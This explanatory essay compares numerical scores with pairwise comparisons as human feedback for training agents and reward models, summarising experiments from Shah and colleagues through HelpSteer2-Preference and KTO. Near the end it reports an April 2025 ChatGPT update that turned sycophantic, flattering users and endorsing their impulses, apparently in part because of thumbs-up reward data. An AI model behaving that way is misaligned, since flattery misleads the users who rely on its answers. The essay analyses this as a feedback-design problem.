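Scoring seems to give strictly more information than comparing, since a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, a choice between two items can take only two, and the order can be worked out from the scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, which reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers for items or to compare the same items in pairs. The team then converted the numbers into orders and counted how often each method ordered a pair incorrectly.

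| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
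| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

(The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. Times are medians for a whole form.)

People made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in every task. If they compared two distances by estimating each one and checking which was larger, they should do no better than people who wrote their estimates down. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way, so the argument that scores contain all the information in a comparison does not hold for human judges.

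But the advantage varies widely. It is largest for distances between cities, which few people can estimate in numbers. It is small for rating search results and taglines, which is a matter of opinion and so the closest of the seven tasks to judging how well an agent behaves.

Fewer errors per judgement do not settle the matter, because each comparison also tells the program less. To weigh the two, the team assumed that every item has a true value. A score is that value plus a random error with variance σ_c². A comparison reports which of two values is larger after adding a random error, with variance σ_o², to the difference. If people give n scores spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the estimated values is

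dσ_c² / n

With 10 items, 100 scores and a typical error of 2 points, the error for scores is 10 × 4 / 100 = 0.4. For comparisons, the team proved only that the error lies between two multiples of dσ_o² / n. These multiples depend on how widely the items' values range relative to the noise. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so once there is plenty of data, collecting more will not change which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that the choice depends on the noise and the range of values but not on the number of judgements or items.

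The theorem is weak as a practical threshold. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 10, the two multiples are about 0.0002 and 84, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons. The team's advice to try both methods first on a few items with known answers is more useful than the formula.

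They also tried this on three of their own tasks. They drew five people at random from each group, estimated the items' values from their answers, and repeated this a hundred times. For distances, the squared error was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were about equal, at 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons. For piano notes, comparisons did slightly better, but the gap was much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the items' order better in all three tasks, and order matters more than exact values if a program only needs to know which behaviour is best.

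One drawback of comparing, which scoring avoids, is that somebody must choose which pairs to show. If people compare items within two groups and only one pair links the groups, the team's bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square.

### Two raters who agree

Much of the noise in scores comes from pooling scores from people who use the scale differently. Suppose Ann and Ben each give three clips a score out of 10. They have the same opinion of each clip, but Ben's score is always 5 plus half of Ann's.

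| Clip | Ann | Ben | Ann, adjusted | Ben, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

If the program has Ben's score of 7 for clip B and Ann's score of 6 for clip C, it will rank B higher, although both people prefer C. Asking either of them to compare the two clips gives the right answer, because neither the constant nor the factor can change the order of one person's judgements.

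Another remedy, shown in the last two columns, is to subtract each person's average and divide by the spread of their scores. This makes Ann's and Ben's scores identical, but it works only if they have seen clips of similar quality. If Ben had rated only B and C, his average would be 7.5 and clip B would come out below average.

Comparisons don't remove the factor completely either. Suppose the gap on each person's scale also determines how reliably they choose, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Ann, with a gap of 2, would then pick C over B 88% of the time, and Ben, with a gap of 1, would do so 73% of the time. Both still usually make the right choice, but Ben's narrower scale makes him less consistent.

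Real raters differ in how generous they are and in how often they give extreme scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. One rater gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The correlation between each rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored and from 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared.

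The gain in agreement is real but modest. Raters also still had personal habits when making comparisons. Some never declared a tie, and one did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Scoring and comparing often measure nearly the same thing. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with scores calculated from people's comparisons.

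### Half an hour of each

The most direct test of the two methods for training agents is in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Twenty people without expertise in the tasks each spent 30 minutes marking single clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. Seven trained a simulated cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

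To learn from the marks, the program adds up its predicted reward for each clip, sorts the clips by this total, and sets the boundary between "bad" and "good" so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. A strict trainer who calls 70 of 100 clips bad only moves the boundary, so the method is partly protected against the constant in Ben's scores.

Ratings did about as well as comparisons with the cheetah and better with the swimmer. The cheetah average includes one rating session that went very badly, while every other cheetah session ended with a positive score. Both methods could teach the backflip. The researchers thought the best backflip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted, but that was a subjective judgment of two videos. With only seven people per task, these results are stronger evidence that ratings can compete with comparisons than that they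 are better.

White's participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Because a comparison covers two clips, they still got through more clips a minute by comparing (about 17) than by rating (14). This is compatible with the result from Shah and colleagues, whose participants finished faster when they compared. Similarity between clips also affects speed. With the cheetah, whose clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

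In the questionnaires, people found comparing more demanding and discouraging than scoring, though they liked the two methods equally. Christiano and colleagues had reported from their own experience that it was easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Both can be true, because a judgement can be tiring to make and still be consistent.

Participants chose between only two marks, so each rating carried at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison without ties. The user study did not test finer scales. One of the researchers tried scales of two to eight classes on the cheetah, with three runs each, and found that three to seven worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one, so no single number of classes seems best.

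### Keeping only the order

Some recent methods collect scores but use only their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced one called R4. It repeatedly takes one clip from each rating class, ranks these clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to bring the ranks closer to the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The error does not depend on how far apart the person thinks "bad" and "good" are.

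On six simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons. It learned significantly faster than all three in three tasks and reached higher final scores in four. A program labelled the clips according to their true reward, and each method received the same number of labels. Equal numbers favour comparisons in one way, because at White and colleagues' speeds a person could make only about 620 comparisons in the time it takes to give 1,000 ratings. But they also favour ratings, because an error-free rating on a scale of several classes carries more information than an error-free choice between two clips.

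The study also tested R4 on human ratings, which were less consistent than the simulated ones. Eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or two tasks, and chose to use between 4 and 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. R4 still learned almost as well from these ratings as from simulated ones, and it learned better from them than White and colleagues' method did. None of the eight people compared clips, so the study didn't test R4 against learning from human comparisons.

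Ji and Chen also kept only the order, but of live scores. They reused the recordings of the 50 people who had trained GUIDE agents by moving a mouse. Their program takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. It treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A trainer's standards can drift over ten minutes without doing much harm, because the program never compares a score from the start of the session with one from the end.

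After the trainers left, one set of agents continued to learn from a model fitted to the scores, and another from a model fitted to the pairs. With feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on tests of cognitive skill, the pairs worked better in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, the pairs did slightly worse than the scores in the treasure-hunting game. Drawing pairs from short windows corrects for drifting standards but not for careless feedback.

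A further version had the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair and used the average vote as the label. It did best in every game, and in the two maze games it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. But each score-based agent learned from one person, while agents in this version learned from all 50 trainers. Ji and Chen did not report a version that pooled the score models in the same way, so the gain may come from pooling trainers rather than from comparing clips.

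In simulation, an agent can learn as well from comparisons as from numerical scores. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) had a program generate comparisons between actions from its own estimates of their value. An agent that learned from these comparisons matched or beat a standard reward-based algorithm on six control tasks.

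### What simulated raters assume

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of feedback types, simulated the feedback with a program rather than collecting it from people. It tested six types in ten environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that gave a value to a cluster of similar situations, and descriptions that compared two such clusters. The program generated about 10,000 labels for each type. Descriptions generally led to the best agents, and other types of feedback equalled or outperformed comparisons across the environments.

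Metz and colleagues take this as a challenge to the assumption that comparisons are better. The result does show that a reward model has no built-in difficulty with scores. But the usual case for comparisons is about people, and here a program simulated people's errors. It added random errors to the ratings. For comparisons, it added errors to the underlying rewards, so mistakes mostly affected pairs of similar quality, and the closest pairs had already been left out. All the simulated ratings used one common scale, so the Ann and Ben problem did not arise. Increasing the noise harmed both ratings and comparisons more than descriptions, but a simulation cannot show which of them is noisier in real life.

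A similar problem affects the main early test of letting people say how strongly they prefer one clip to another. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) proposed replacing the choice of left, right or equal with any value from 0 to 1. With 700 or 1,400 labels, agents trained on these graded preferences earned more reward than agents trained on plain choices in four of five simulated robot tasks. In the fifth, Hopper, all the methods earned about the same reward.

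The strengths came from a formula based on the true reward. It takes the better clip's reward, places it on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to all the clips so far, and converts that into a strength. It ignores how much better that clip is than the other. If rewards run from 0 to 100, a clip worth 90 against one worth 89 gets a strength of 0.95, which is close to absolute preference, while a clip worth 30 against one worth 0 gets 0.65. Cao and colleagues therefore added something closer to a score for the winner to each choice. Their result suggests that knowing how good a clip is can help a program that otherwise learns only from choices, but it is little evidence about whether people can reliably report the strength of a preference.

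### Both judgements on the same answers

Language models offered a better chance to test this with people, because annotators can read two answers, score them and then choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both scores and choices for about 7,000 pairs of answers. The annotators first scored each answer for helpfulness and other qualities on five-point scales. They then chose one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

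The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. But when two answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In 7.4% of the sample, annotators showed no overall preference even though the scores differed by at least a point.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converts each pair of ratings into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal" and checks whether the result matches the ranking that people gave directly. By this measure, anyone who gives two answers a 3 and then prefers one of them counts as inconsistent. Often the scale is just too short to show a small preference, so a high rate of disagreement between ratings and rankings does not mean that people contradict themselves that often.

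Annotators still disagreed when they compared pairs. Their raw preferences scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs that still divided people or came out as near-ties. They compared this with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores, but the high figure is largely a result of the filtering.

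They then trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strength setting a minimum gap in reward | 91.5% |
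| Comparisons, with strength setting the weight of each pair | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

In the fourth row, a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". This change nearly closed the gap with scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information people gave. Combining scores and comparisons worked best, reaching 94.1% after a final adjustment that pushed the model further in the direction the comparisons had moved it.

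The overall figures also combine subjects with different results. On mathematics and code, direction-only comparisons did better than scores, at 97.9% against 95.8%, but on safety they did worse, at 90.5% against 94.6%.

This is the fairest of the tests, but two of its features help explain the near-tie. Annotators saw both answers when scoring them, so the scores were probably already partly comparative. And RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better answer. A model trained on scores can also indicate whether either answer is any good, because its outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, like the ratings. The best model trained on comparisons gave the benchmark's answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to its scores for other answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scores for discarding bad training data, and comparisons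 for training a model by reinforcement learning.

They also report that turning five-point scores into comparisons worked poorly, whereas Ji and Chen gained from a similar conversion. The scales may explain the difference. Ji and Chen's scores come from mouse positions, which are almost continuous, and their windows last only five seconds, so the order of scores within a window contains detail that fitting the scores directly can lose. Whole-number scores from 0 to 4 often tie, and the conversion cannot recover a preference between tied items.

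### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Language model training has also returned to single judgements, which mark one answer as good or bad. The usual way to learn from comparisons without a reward model is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need answers in pairs. It compares the change in an answer's probability with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall from the original. Training pushes answers marked good above that point and answers marked bad below it.

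KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In most of these tests, though, the researchers made the marks by splitting up existing comparisons, labelling each chosen answer good and each rejected one bad. The result shows that a program can learn well from unpaired marks, but not whether people who see one answer at a time would mark it as reliably as people who see two. Unpaired marks are attractive in practice because products already collect them in large numbers.

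In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on marks of this kind, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, the account does not show how much of the problem the thumbs data caused.

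A ChatGPT user's thumbs-up resembles a TAMER trainer's plus, but the trainer means to teach one agent and sees its behaviour change within minutes, while the user wants help with something else. The user's rating refers to a finished answer, so the program does not have to work out which of the last few seconds it was about. But the company pools the rating with those of many other people and trains on them later. Because of this delay, a user who rewards flattery gets no early warning of the mistake, whereas a trainer who praises a bad move may soon see the agent repeat it and can start to punish it.

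Asking for comparisons would not necessarily have prevented this, because someone who enjoys being agreed with can simply choose the more agreeable answer.
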